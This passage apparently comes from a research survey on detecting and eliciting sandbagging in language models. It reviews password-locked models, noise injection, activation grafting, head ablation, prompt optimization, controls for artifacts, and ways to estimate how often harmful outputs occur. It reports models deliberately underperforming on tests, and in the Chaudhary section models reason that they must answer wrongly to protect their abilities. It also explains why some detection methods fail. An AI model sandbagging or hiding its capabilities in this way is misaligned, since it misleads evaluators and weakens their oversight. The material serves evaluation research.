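A single demonstration recovered all of the hidden performance every time, and sometimes raised scores further. On the hacking exercises, it raised Oak's score by 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the gain from the demonstration greatly overstated how much Oak had been holding back.

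The honest models' gains explain some of the wrong verdicts. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on advanced science, which kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging. Keeping the best of several saved copies also biases the results toward gains, because scores vary partly by chance.

Apart from tic-tac-toe, where copying was enough to win, the smallest gain on a sandbagged test was 17 points and the largest gain in an honest model was 10. A cut-off between these values would have separated the two groups, but nobody could have known where to set it before seeing the answers. Both sandbagging models also came from the same version of Llama, so another model might not fit the pattern.

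### How much a gain should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' rule shows how gains in honest models weaken detection. Let S mean that a model is sandbagging, H that it is honest, and G that its score rises by at least 10 points after the demonstration. Then:

P(S | G) = P(G | S) P(S) / [P(G | S) P(S) + P(G | H) P(H)]

All five sandbagged cases in the game had such a gain, as did 3 of the 12 cases involving Baobab, Maple and Yew. For illustration, suppose that an auditor tests 1,000 models, 100 of which are sandbagging, and that 90 percent of the sandbagging models and 25 percent of the honest ones gain this much.

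Of the 100 sandbagging models, 90 gain at least 10 points, and 225 of the 900 honest models do too. So 90 of the 315 models that gain this much are sandbagging, or 29 percent. A gain of at least 10 points therefore raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10 to 29 percent, which justifies more investigation but not an accusation.

The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only how often honest models gain.

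| Honest models that gain at least 10 points | Probability of sandbagging after a gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

In the first row, the procedure helps honest and sandbagging models equally often, so a gain is not evidence of sandbagging. This is roughly what happened with handwritten prompts in the game. The result also depends on how common sandbagging is. If only 1 percent of models sandbag and 25 percent of honest ones gain, a model that gains has only a 3.5 percent chance of being a sandbagger.

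Finding no gain can be more informative than finding one. In the original example, 10 sandbagging models and 675 honest ones show no gain, so the probability that such a model is sandbagging falls from 10 to 1.5 percent. This assumes that the procedure unlocks 90 percent of sandbagging models. Five planted cases are too few to establish that rate, and a model that had learned to resist training might not respond.

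Running more tests makes false alarms more likely. If an honest model has a 25 percent chance of a large gain on each of four independent tests, it has a 68 percent chance of at least one. A prompt search that starts many times and reports its best result has the same problem, unless the evaluator runs an equally long search on honest models for comparison.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task where they can. This would give capability evaluators a better score but wouldn't explain why the first one was low. The researchers still see a need for detection, because developers should know whether their models are deceiving them.

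### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) looked for a sign of sandbagging that would not appear in honest models. They added slightly larger random numbers to a model's weights at each step and retested it. This should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it ruins the skill, so the score would rise and then fall.

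They measured this with an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.29 for sandbagging ones. Most of the sandbagging models were instructed to answer wrongly, but two were password-locked, with ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96 percent of the time on models it was not trained on.

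One case involved no instruction to underperform. The researchers told Mistral Large to do its best on mathematics problems, but also let it read a developer's note saying that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. Its ratio was 1.5, compared with 1.08 when the note said the model would not be deployed if it did badly.

Measuring improvement as a ratio allows larger gains for models that start with low scores. A model that scores 9 percent can improve more than tenfold, while one that scores 90 percent can improve by only a ninth. The honest models in the comparison were generally the same models as the sandbagging ones, but making an effort, so they would have started with higher scores. A harder test would use honest models that are as weak as the sandbagging ones appear.

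When Taylor and colleagues tried noise on Cedar and Oak after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on sandbagged tests and 1.04 on tests where the models performed well. The ratio was also higher the further a model had fallen below the original Llama model's score (a correlation of 0.74), both with and without the password. Noise therefore seems to show that a model could do better, but not whether it is deliberately holding back.

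### Setting internal activity to its honest value

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, returned to the failure of steering in *The Elicitation Game*. They recorded a model's internal activity on about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging responses. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gave a direction, v, which they scaled to length 1. While the model answered new questions, they changed its activity, h, as follows:

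h → h − (h · v)v + tv

The product h · v is the activity's current position along the direction, and t is its average position when the model is honest. Reference-grafting moves the activity to t, whereas ordinary steering pushes it by a fixed amount from wherever it is. The researchers did this at no more than five layers, which they chose by how closely the altered model's answer probabilities matched the honest ones.

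On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden performance in 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning did about as well, while noise recovered at most 3 percent. The method recovered 94 and 99 percent in two models from Hofstätter and colleagues, but only 44 percent in a third.

In one small model, Le and colleagues gradually moved the internal activity from its locked position toward its honest one. Accuracy stayed low until about 60 percent of the way, then rose steeply. They think this threshold explains why steering often fails, because too small a push changes almost nothing. A prompt search could have a similar problem, since partial progress inside the model might hardly affect a score based on correct answers.

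The method failed on circuit-broken models. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, grafting slightly lowered performance, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 percent. On one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models, grafting appeared to recover 89 percent when the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's written replies were often incoherent, and counting only the coherent ones reduced the figure to 35 percent.

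The same direction can also help detect sandbagging. A direction fitted on school science identified sandbagging on dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost perfectly, but only when the kind of sandbagging was the same. Directions from models instructed to fail were no use for detecting a password lock, or vice versa.

An auditor would need examples of the suspect model both answering honestly and holding back in the way under investigation. Le and colleagues had the passwords, but an auditor who had one could simply type it in instead of searching for a prompt. In a small test without the password, they recovered about 28 percent.

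### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They measured how strongly each pair of heads' outputs varied together over 400 questions and kept the strongest quarter of these links. They then sorted the heads into closely linked groups and looked for the heads that lost the most links to their own group when the model sandbagged.

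Switching off these heads just before the answer could restore much of the hidden performance. When told to answer wrongly, Qwen3-32B scored 27 percent on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. It scored 65 percent with the selected heads off, and still 27 percent with the same number of random heads off. Honest performance fell by no more than 1.25 points in any model tested this way. In a stronger version, the researchers replaced each selected head's output with a small adjustment trained on a few correct answers.

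Simple prompts sometimes did as well. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score to 73 percent. But on Mistral-24B, the same approach lowered the score from 24 to 16 percent, while switching off heads raised it to 53 percent.

The researchers also tried the trained version on four of Hofstätter and colleagues' models. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly under each method. The instruct models have had extra training to follow instructions.

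| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained head adjustments | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The head adjustments clearly beat simple prompts on only one of the four models. On the other three, an evaluator could have done about as well by starting the model's reply with words that committed it to a correct answer. Fine-tuning worked poorly on the locked models, but Taylor and Le each recovered nearly everything with it, so a single failed fine-tuning run doesn't prove that a model is weak.

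The method also needs a sample of honest behavior. Niyigaba and colleagues got theirs by writing the opening words of the model's responses instead of using the password, because this already recovered part of the hidden skill. If no prompt or prefix unlocks anything, the auditor has no honest sample to compare.

### What nobody has tried with optimized prompts

These studies provide very little evidence about gradient-guided search. *The Elicitation Game* compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning, and the noise experiments compared models with and without random changes to their weights. Taylor and colleagues list no gradient-optimized prompts among their methods, even for the second phase, when the rules would have allowed them. Niyigaba and colleagues used only worked examples and prewritten openings as prompts.

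The closest test comes from Le and colleagues, who trained one soft prompt to use on every question with their circuit-broken models. It recovered no more than 2 percent of the hidden performance. This is weak evidence against soft prompts in general, because it was a side experiment on the models for which grafting also failed and fine-tuning largely failed. They also mention earlier attacks that got past circuit-breaking by optimizing the input vectors separately for each request, but those attacks were meant to overcome refusals.

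No study in this group used GCG or EPO to look for a hard prompt that would restore a sandbagging model's score. Graham and colleagues searched for sandbagging passwords with the opposite aim, to make a model answer wrongly. The closest success came from an adapted GCG, which recovered most of the accuracy an unlearned model had lost. But that model had noise in its internal activity, which may be easier or harder to overcome than a trained habit of imitating a weaker model.

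Cedar and Oak show why such a search might have difficulty. Cedar's password is three reserved tokens that have no meaning and do not occur in ordinary text, so a search limited to ordinary text could never find it, though another prompt might still unlock Cedar. Oak performs well when its tool descriptions are indented with two spaces and badly when they use the usual four. A search that added a few words to the end of the prompt would not change the indentation, and one that swapped single tokens in the descriptions might have to alter many lines before Oak performed well.

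Researchers would have to run the same search on a sandbagging model and a weak one to find out whether optimized prompts can distinguish them. Yew would be a good control because it really is as weak as Cedar pretends to be. They would optimize the prompt on some questions and measure the gain on others, so that the gain could not come from answers contained in the prompt. If Cedar gained 15 points and Yew gained 2, the search would have revealed a difference that handwritten prompts did not. If both gained 10, the result would be useless for detection, although it might still improve a capability estimate.

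### Comparing two framings of the same task

An auditor can also look for sandbagging without unlocking anything, by giving a model the same task under two framings. Tice and colleagues did this with Mistral Large, changing only the threat in the developer's note. Nobody had trained or told the model to underperform, but the researchers had given it a motive to do so.

The same approach could test a model that nobody has tampered with. A developer worried that its model quietly does worse work on safety research could write two versions of each coding task, one presented as safety research and the other as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Suppose the model completes 10 percent of the tasks under the safety framing and 16 percent under the capabilities framing, with enough tasks to rule out chance.

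Evaluators can make this comparison without knowing how good the model really is. On its own, a score of 10 percent looks like that of a model that finds the tasks hard. Since the tasks are matched, the higher score of 16 percent under the other framing suggests that the model could have done more of the safety work. It might be holding back under both framings, so 16 percent is only a lower bound on its ability. A model that underperforms whatever the framing, as Cedar does without its password, might show no gap.

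The safety framing might also make the tasks harder to understand. To check this, the developer could run both versions on a comparable model it believes is honest. If that model performed equally well on both, the wording would be a less likely explanation.

A gap would not show why the model held back. The model might, for example, have ethical doubts about the work. If it refused openly, the evaluator would know that the score did not measure its ability, but if it did worse work without saying so, it would appear to lack skill.

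Matched framings only test a difference someone has thought of. Gradient-guided search could help when nobody knows what to vary. It could start from a task the model does badly and look for small, fluent changes to the prompt that make a correct next step more likely. If many of the successful changes explained who would benefit from the work, for example, researchers could suspect that the model had held back because of ethical doubts, and test that idea with new matched tasks.

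Evaluators would have to try each change to the prompt under both framings. Suppose an added sentence raises the score under the safety framing from 10 to 15 percent. If it also raises the score under the other framing from 16 to 21 percent, it probably just makes the prompt better. If the score under the other framing stays at 16 percent, the sentence may be removing whatever made the model hold back.

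On long research tasks, the search could target a single recorded decision, such as whether to continue with a working solution or abandon it. Running the same search on the honest comparison model would help show whether the sentences found in the first search were specific to the suspected model.

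## Does an optimized prompt reveal a behavior or create it?

When a search finds a prompt that makes a model lie or answer a difficult question, the model may already have had that tendency or skill. But the search may also have forced the output by finding an unusual input, in which case the result is an artifact that reflects the search more than the model.

Critics can raise this possibility about almost any result. A language model gives every text some probability after every prompt, and the search raises the probability of whichever text the researcher chose. With enough optimization, it might get almost any model to write almost anything. If so, a prompt that made a model announce that it would deceive its users would be evidence only that someone had searched for such an announcement. In Kaur's terms, the search would succeed as often with safe models as with unsafe ones.

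### How much of the output an input can dictate

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured this kind of control in models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights. Fort used gradients to adjust the vectors that represent the first tokens of an input, much as in a soft prompt, so that the model would write an exact string of randomly chosen tokens. No model tends to write one particular random string, so every success was an artifact of the optimization.

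Adjusting a single vector could dictate about 24 tokens of output in a model with 70 million weights, and more than 100 in models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion. These are the lengths at which half of the attempts succeeded. The length grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

t = κa

Here a is the number of adjusted vectors, t is the number of output tokens they can control, and κ is a constant that differs between models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the vector controlled the output just as strongly when 100 unrelated tokens separated them.

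Real tokens gave much less control. In the same small model, Fort had to replace about 33 input tokens to force four random output tokens, or roughly eight input tokens per output token. The search went through the positions only once, so a better search might need fewer. Ordinary sentences should also be easier to force than random strings, because the model can already predict much of their text.

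The objection is therefore almost literally true of soft prompts with short target texts. Whether it holds for hard prompts depends on how much of the output the prompt has to specify.

### How many answers fit in a prompt

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000^20 possible 20-token prompts, or about 2^340, so such a prompt can carry about 340 bits of information. Specifying the answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so in principle the prompt could fix 340 / 2 = 170 answers. If every prompt produced a different set of answers to 170 four-option questions, then for any such test, some prompt would make the model answer every question correctly, even if the model knew nothing about the subject.

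Real models use this capacity inefficiently. In Fort's 70-million-parameter model, controlling one bit of output took about 8 bits of input with real tokens and about 22 with adjusted vectors. The table applies these rates to a model whose embeddings contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each.

| Prompt | Bits it can hold | Answers it could fix in principle | Answers at Fort's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
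| 20 real tokens | 340 | 170 | about 20 |
| 1 soft-prompt vector | 65,536 | 32,768 | about 1,500 |
| 20 soft-prompt vectors | 1.3 million | 655,000 | about 30,000 |

The last column is a rough extrapolation from one very small model that was made to output random tokens. In a larger model, though, Fort found the same limit when one set of vectors had to produce a different target in each of up to eight contexts, which is similar to using one prompt for several questions.

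A high score on the questions used in the search can therefore mean very little. Łucki and colleagues optimized each prompt on six questions, whose answers contain only 12 bits of information. A single token can carry 17 bits, so it could encode all six answers. Their evidence that the model still had the knowledge came from the rest of the test. Even a perfect score on the whole test would prove little if the researchers had trained a soft prompt on all of it.

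### What new questions can settle

Scoring a prompt on held-out questions, which the search never used, guards against stored answers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, show how much weaker the evidence is without them. They prove that a prompt's success rate on the questions used to choose it will be close to its rate on new questions of the same kind if the number of questions, N, is large enough:

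N ≥ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

L is the length of the prompt in tokens, T is the size of the vocabulary, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two rates, and δ is the acceptable chance that the gap is larger. For a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 128,000, a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of error, N is about 199,000. If the evaluator chooses the prompt before testing it on fresh questions, a standard calculation shows that about 185 questions are enough for the same assurance.

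The larger number is a worst-case guarantee, and many prompts will carry over to new questions after being optimized on far fewer. But Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some model and some task, a 20-token prompt can fit about 54 questions and still do at least 90 points worse on new ones.

The length of an answer can also help show whether the prompt supplied its content. An arbitrary 1,000-token text takes about 17,000 bits to specify, 50 times what a 20-token prompt can hold. Yu and colleagues use this kind of count to prove that short prompts cannot produce every long answer. If a short prompt leads a model to write long, working programs for new tasks, most of their content must come from the model and the task descriptions.

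None of this helps much with a single bad output. If a researcher searches for a prompt that makes a model write "I will delete the log file", the researcher has already supplied the sentence, so the model has no unseen answer to get right. A longer reply would not help either, because a short instruction to act like a villain can produce pages of villainous text.

If the model deleted log files in every new situation where the researcher tested the prompt, that would rule out an effect tied to one situation. But a prompt that works like an order to delete log files would produce the same result. An order to try hard is acceptable in a capability evaluation, because the model still needs the skill to follow it, but a propensity evaluation is meant to show what the model does when nobody orders it to misbehave.

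### Image classifiers with new jobs

Success on new questions shows that the model and the prompt can do the task together, but not how much each contributes. For example, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that image classifiers can be made to do tasks that nobody trained them for.

They started with six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They placed a small picture in the middle of a large frame and used gradients to choose the frame's colors, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The same frame had to work for every picture. In one task, the network had to count white squares. They assigned its first ten categories to the numbers one to ten without regard to meaning, so "white shark" stood for three and "ostrich" for ten.

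The networks counted the squares correctly 97.6 to 99.99 percent of the time. With other frames, they recognized 95 to 98 percent of handwritten digits that the researchers had not used to design the frames. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, they scored 59 to 69 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

One explanation is that digits resemble photographs enough for the networks' existing skills to carry over. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits, which removed any resemblance, and designed new frames. Accuracy stayed at about 97 percent.

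The researchers also repeated the digit task with networks whose weights were random. Five of the six scored between 10 and 45 percent, so the original training usually mattered a great deal. The sixth scored 93 percent without any training. They could not tell whether the other random networks were less flexible or just harder to optimize. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) still describes when and why reprogramming works as largely a mystery.

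This is stronger evidence against soft prompts than against hard ones, because the frame in the counting task contained about 264,000 adjustable numbers, far more than a 20-token prompt can specify. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extends the method to text, but by learning a transformation of the input instead of adding a few fixed tokens.

Elsayed and colleagues also explain why some networks cannot be reprogrammed. In a purely linear network, the score for each answer is the sum of one part that depends on the picture and another that depends on the frame. The frame adds the same amount whatever the picture shows, so it can push the network toward a particular answer but cannot change how the picture affects the scores. Optimized prompts can also raise a language model's test score by pushing it toward a particular answer regardless of the question.

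### Facts that a model seemed to know

Researchers used AutoPrompt to estimate how many facts a language model had stored. In their test, LAMA, a model fills in blanks such as the city where Dante was born. BERT, an early language model, got 31.1 percent of the facts right with handwritten prompts and 42.2 percent with AutoPrompt's. AutoPrompt had optimized its prompts on a separate set of facts, and knowing one person's birthplace should not help a model guess another's. The improvement therefore seemed to come from knowledge that the handwritten prompts had missed.

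In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) found that facts about some people and places help predict facts about others. In the test, 60 percent of the answers about native languages were French, and 72 percent of those about continents were Antarctica. A simple classifier that used only the words in each name, with no language model, got 24.6 percent of the test facts right. It learned, for example, that organizations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

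Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts could exploit such patterns by searching for prompts on a version of BERT with random weights. This version had stored no facts, so any success beyond luck had to come from the facts used in the search. Their soft-prompt method, OptiPrompt, still got some answers right, mostly by making the model give the most common answer. In a similar test, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a trained prefix for a random version of GPT-2 also seemed to learn the most common label.

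AutoPrompt's prompts for the real BERT relied partly on a shortcut, not only on stored facts. For six kinds of fact, they made BERT give the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. The prompt for positions people had held produced "bishop" for every person in the test. The control with the fully random model missed this shortcut, probably because that model was too hard to optimize, and AutoPrompt got nothing right with it.

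Zhong and colleagues then split the facts into two groups. They called a fact easy if they could predict it from the training facts alone, and put the rest in the other group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

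AutoPrompt gained almost 27 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its gain could have come from patterns in the answers. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, so it probably recovered some knowledge. The split between easy and hard facts is imperfect, because BERT may also know many of the easy facts, and some hard ones may follow patterns that the researchers missed.

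A test of dangerous knowledge could have the same weakness. If the correct option tended to be the longest, a prompt that led the model to choose long options would raise its score on new questions too. Evaluators therefore have to check for such patterns as well as keep the two sets of questions separate.

### What prompts can teach

A prompt influences a language model mainly through its attention heads. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text, and the weights depend on how relevant it finds each one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, calculated what happens when someone adds a trained vector at the start. If the head gives this vector a share α of its attention, then:

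new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × b

The vector determines b, which is the same for every text. The share α can vary, but the head's relative attention to the other tokens stays the same. In the researchers' example, if a head at "tomato" attends most to "salad", adding a vector cannot make it attend most to another word in that text, though changing the weights can.

Petrov and colleagues studied a small model trained only to sort numbers in ascending order. Further training of its weights taught it to sort them in descending order, but adding trained vectors at every layer did not. They conclude that prompts can bring out skills a model already has and combine them for similar tasks, but may be unable to teach a task that needs new patterns of attention.

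This makes it more plausible that a successful hard prompt has drawn on existing skills, but doesn't guarantee it. The equation describes a single layer that receives the same text as before, whereas a vector added in an early layer changes what later layers receive. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes, especially long ones, substantially changed attention patterns in practice. Combining existing skills can also produce a new and dangerous one. In theory, prompts can make some transformers imitate a wide range of functions (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, 2024).

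Soft prompts can change a model's behavior more than hard ones can. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Li and colleagues tested both on small networks that predict coin flips. They trained a transformer on coins with every possible bias, then looked for a prompt that would prepare it for a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made its predictions about as good as possible, but none of the 64 possible six-token hard prompts did.

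They also tried soft prompts on a transformer with random weights. With the right vectors, it predicted flips of a coin of unknown bias nearly as well as possible, although its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than those used to train the prompt. Because the transformer had not learned to predict anything beforehand, the soft prompt clearly helped to create this skill instead of just revealing it.

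No soft prompt could fully prepare the trained transformer for a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, but retraining the weights could. Results from a soft prompt may therefore overstate what a model could do before the search and still fall short of what further training could achieve.

### Bad contexts and jailbreaks

Researchers have debated which inputs should count in propensity evaluations. Irving, Bloom and Korbak started one such discussion with *Eliciting bad contexts*, a 2025 post. They imagine a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense knows of a related context in which it would behave badly, for example by inserting a security hole into code. The problem is to find that second context. They recognized that jailbreaks complicate the search, because some input may always produce bad output, even from a model that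 is not misbehaving in any meaningful sense.

A commenter cited Fort's results to argue that if one adjusted vector can control more than 100 tokens, it makes little sense to require that no context leads to bad behavior. The commenter suggested looking for sustained bad behavior instead. For example, a model that carries out a long plan to seize power has to choose one harmful action after another, whereas an artifact might produce only one bad sentence.

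Irving agreed that this was a serious problem that made it hard to know how to use adversarial search, but doubted that looking at the output would be enough, because a strong jailbreak might also start a long run of harmful behavior. Irving still thought it meaningful to ask whether a model was likely to end up behaving this way without someone trying to cause it, and asked for a definition that also restricted the inputs.

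Another commenter proposed allowing only plausible inputs, as judged by a measure such as perplexity. A 20-token text with a perplexity of 115 has a probability of 115^−20 under the language model used to measure it. Since probabilities add up to at most 1, at most 115^20 texts of that length can have a perplexity of 115 or lower. Limiting the search to these texts would reduce the information in the prompt from 340 bits to at most 137, enough to determine at most 68 four-option answers.

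Requiring a prompt to be fluent makes it harder to hide answers in it, but doesn't exclude instructions like "pretend to be an evil robot." A third commenter's proposal comes closer to excluding them. The input should seem like a believable situation to the model, lead it to reason as it would in a real one, and result in bad behavior. An email suggesting that nobody is monitoring the model would fit these criteria better than a string of symbols. But a believable email can still contain an order, so the evaluator also has to decide whether the model is acting on its own tendency or following an instruction.

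### Prompts that made models underperform

This question arose in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026), which used another language model, without gradients, to optimize prompts to make models sandbag. A simple handwritten prompt warning that a high score would lead to the removal of the model's abilities had almost no effect. The table compares accuracy under that prompt and the optimized ones.

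| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.7 → 26.5% | 97.8 → 4.0% | 93.8 → 8.3% |
| School mathematics | 94.5 → 17.5% | 93.8 → 39.8% | 93.7 → 23.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80.8 → 57.3% | 78.8 → 68.2% | 72.2 → 33.3% |
| Programming | 86.6 → 86.6% | 87.8 → 54.9% | 86.0 → 0.0% |

The models could have been confused or getting answers wrong on purpose. Chaudhary examined 2,419 cases in which GPT-4o-mini or Llama answered wrongly with the optimized prompt but correctly with a prompt that encouraged good performance. In 99.3 percent of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned the evaluation or a strategy of doing badly, and replacing that reasoning with the reasoning from the successful run restored the correct answer.

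This is good evidence that the model wasn't merely confused. In one example, it worked out the right sum, then explained that it had to choose a wrong answer to protect itself. The 99.3 percent result from the replacement test is less informative than it looks, because the substituted reasoning usually contained the solution. The test shows that the answer followed from the written reasoning, but not where the motive came from.

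Chaudhary argues that the models were trying to preserve their abilities rather than just following instructions, because the handwritten prompt had no effect, the models wrote about protecting themselves, and they carried out their plans less often on harder tests. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini planned to sandbag but still gave the right answer on 78 percent of the questions it could normally answer.

These reasons do not rule out instruction-following. At least one of the optimized prompts contained a direct order not to exceed a certain score, whereas the handwritten prompt only described what would happen if the model did. The threat that the models repeated in their reasoning also came from the optimized prompts. And a model that was only obeying an order might also obey it less reliably on harder questions.

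The experiment therefore shows that these models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when a prompt gives them a reason and pushes them hard enough. It does not show that they tend to sandbag in ordinary tests, and the near-total failure of the milder prompt is some evidence that they do not.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same optimization with a harmless goal, such as making the models choose the option with the most letters, and give them an equally dramatic reason to do so. If the models complied just as readily, their underperformance would look more like a general tendency to follow forceful prompts.

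### Controls that separate finds from artifacts

Evaluators can test for artifacts with several controls, each of which excludes a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on a control model that should lack the behavior | The search gets this result from any model | The control model may be harder to search |
| Search the suspect model for a control behavior that it should not have | The search can get anything out of this model | The two behaviors may differ in difficulty |
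| Score the prompt on held-out tasks | The prompt stores particular answers | It may exploit a shared pattern or give a general order |
| Use equal search budgets | One model had more chances to fail | The same budget may go further on one model |
| Paraphrase the prompt | The effect depends on an exact string of tokens | The meaning of the prompt may itself demand the behavior |
| Have people check the outputs | The score rewarded something else | The model may never do this without the prompt |

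The best control model resembles the model being tested in everything except the behavior. A model with random weights lacks the behavior, but AutoPrompt's failure with the random BERT shows that such a control can make a search look more trustworthy than it is. For an unlearned model, a better control is a version retrained without the forbidden material, because it is just as fluent and about as easy to search. Evaluators should report how well the search did, for both models, on the questions used to optimize the prompt, because the comparison means little if the search could not fit even those questions on the control model.

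In a capability evaluation, the control behavior can be a scrambled answer key. The evaluator assigns a random "correct" answer to each question and searches for a prompt that makes the model give those answers. Any improvement beyond chance shows how many arbitrary answers the prompt can store. In a propensity evaluation, the control can be a harmless statement similar in length and form to the target statement. If a search can make the model say it will paint the moon green as easily as it can make the model say it will deceive its users, the statement about deception is probably an artifact of the search.

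Unequal search budgets can create a false difference between two models. If each search run has a 2 percent chance of producing a certain bad output from an ordinary model, the chance of getting that output at least once is 87 percent with 100 independent runs and 10 percent with five.

Paraphrasing an optimized prompt tests whether its effect depends on its meaning or its exact wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for facts. In that paper, a model has encoded a fact if any one context brings it out, but knows the fact only if it can recall it however the question is phrased. In a capability evaluation, a skill still counts if it appears with only one odd string. In a propensity evaluation, a behavior is more worrying if it survives many rewordings. A behavior that disappears when the prompt is reworded can still be real, because someone may have planted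 a backdoor that requires an exact password.

Human checks should cover the prompt as well as the output. A reader can notice that a prompt contains the answer or directly orders the behavior, or that a search has taken a shortcut, as when searches on ContextBench inserted the word they were supposed to lead up to. Outputs can also mislead. Automatic scoring would have counted Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores of zero on two tests as the most complete sandbagging, but Chaudhary left the model out of the final results because the zeros seemed to come from invalid answers rather than deliberate mistakes.

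## What does a found prompt say about behavior in ordinary use?

Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes a chatbot give false medical advice, and controls have ruled out an artifact. The developer still has to find out by other means how often users will receive false advice, because the search looks for the highest-scoring prompt, even if users are unlikely to write it.

### From a prompt to a rate

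The rate depends on how often the behavior follows the found prompt, how likely users are to send that prompt or one like it, and how many other kinds of prompt have the same effect. For a service that receives N queries a day:

expected cases per day = N × (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …)

Each term in the sum represents one kind of prompt, where s is its share of all queries and r is the fraction of replies to it that show the behavior. An auditor can estimate r for a found prompt by testing it many times, but still won't know s or the other terms.

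Suppose a chatbot receives 2 billion queries a day, and an auditor has found two prompts that lead it to give false advice. One is an ordinary question about taking two medicines together, with a request to put the answer in a table. The other is a nonsense string of 20 tokens. Suppose also that a user has a 10^−40 chance of accidentally typing any particular string of this kind, and that 10^20 such strings would also lead to false advice.

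| | Medicine question | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain false advice | 2% | 100% |
| Share of queries like it | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10^20 |
| Expected cases | 4 a day | 1 in 137 million years |

A search would select the nonsense string because it produces false advice 50 times as often as the medicine question, but only the medicine question matters in ordinary use. The string would matter too if someone published it and 1,000 people a day pasted it in, because the chatbot would then give false advice 1,000 times a day. How often users enter each prompt depends on what they know and want, so nobody can work it out from the model alone.

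How often users receive false advice also depends on how many kinds of question produce it. If 500 kinds were each as common and as risky as the medicine question, users would receive false advice 2,000 times a day. An auditor can repeat the search from different starting points and count the kinds it finds. If 100 runs find only the same five, there are probably few others that the search could easily find. It may still miss kinds that users send often, because the score doesn't favor common questions.

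### How often the behavior follows one prompt

The simplest way to estimate r is to send the same prompt many times and count the bad replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when each token was the most probable one. When 10,000 replies to each request were sampled, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent.

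Generating 10,000 replies for every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here y₁ to yₖ are the k sampled replies, and h is 1 if a judge model finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The reply has probability p under the original model and q under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case.

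The researchers made their altered models by steering the original model's internal activity away from refusal or toward the unwanted trait. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

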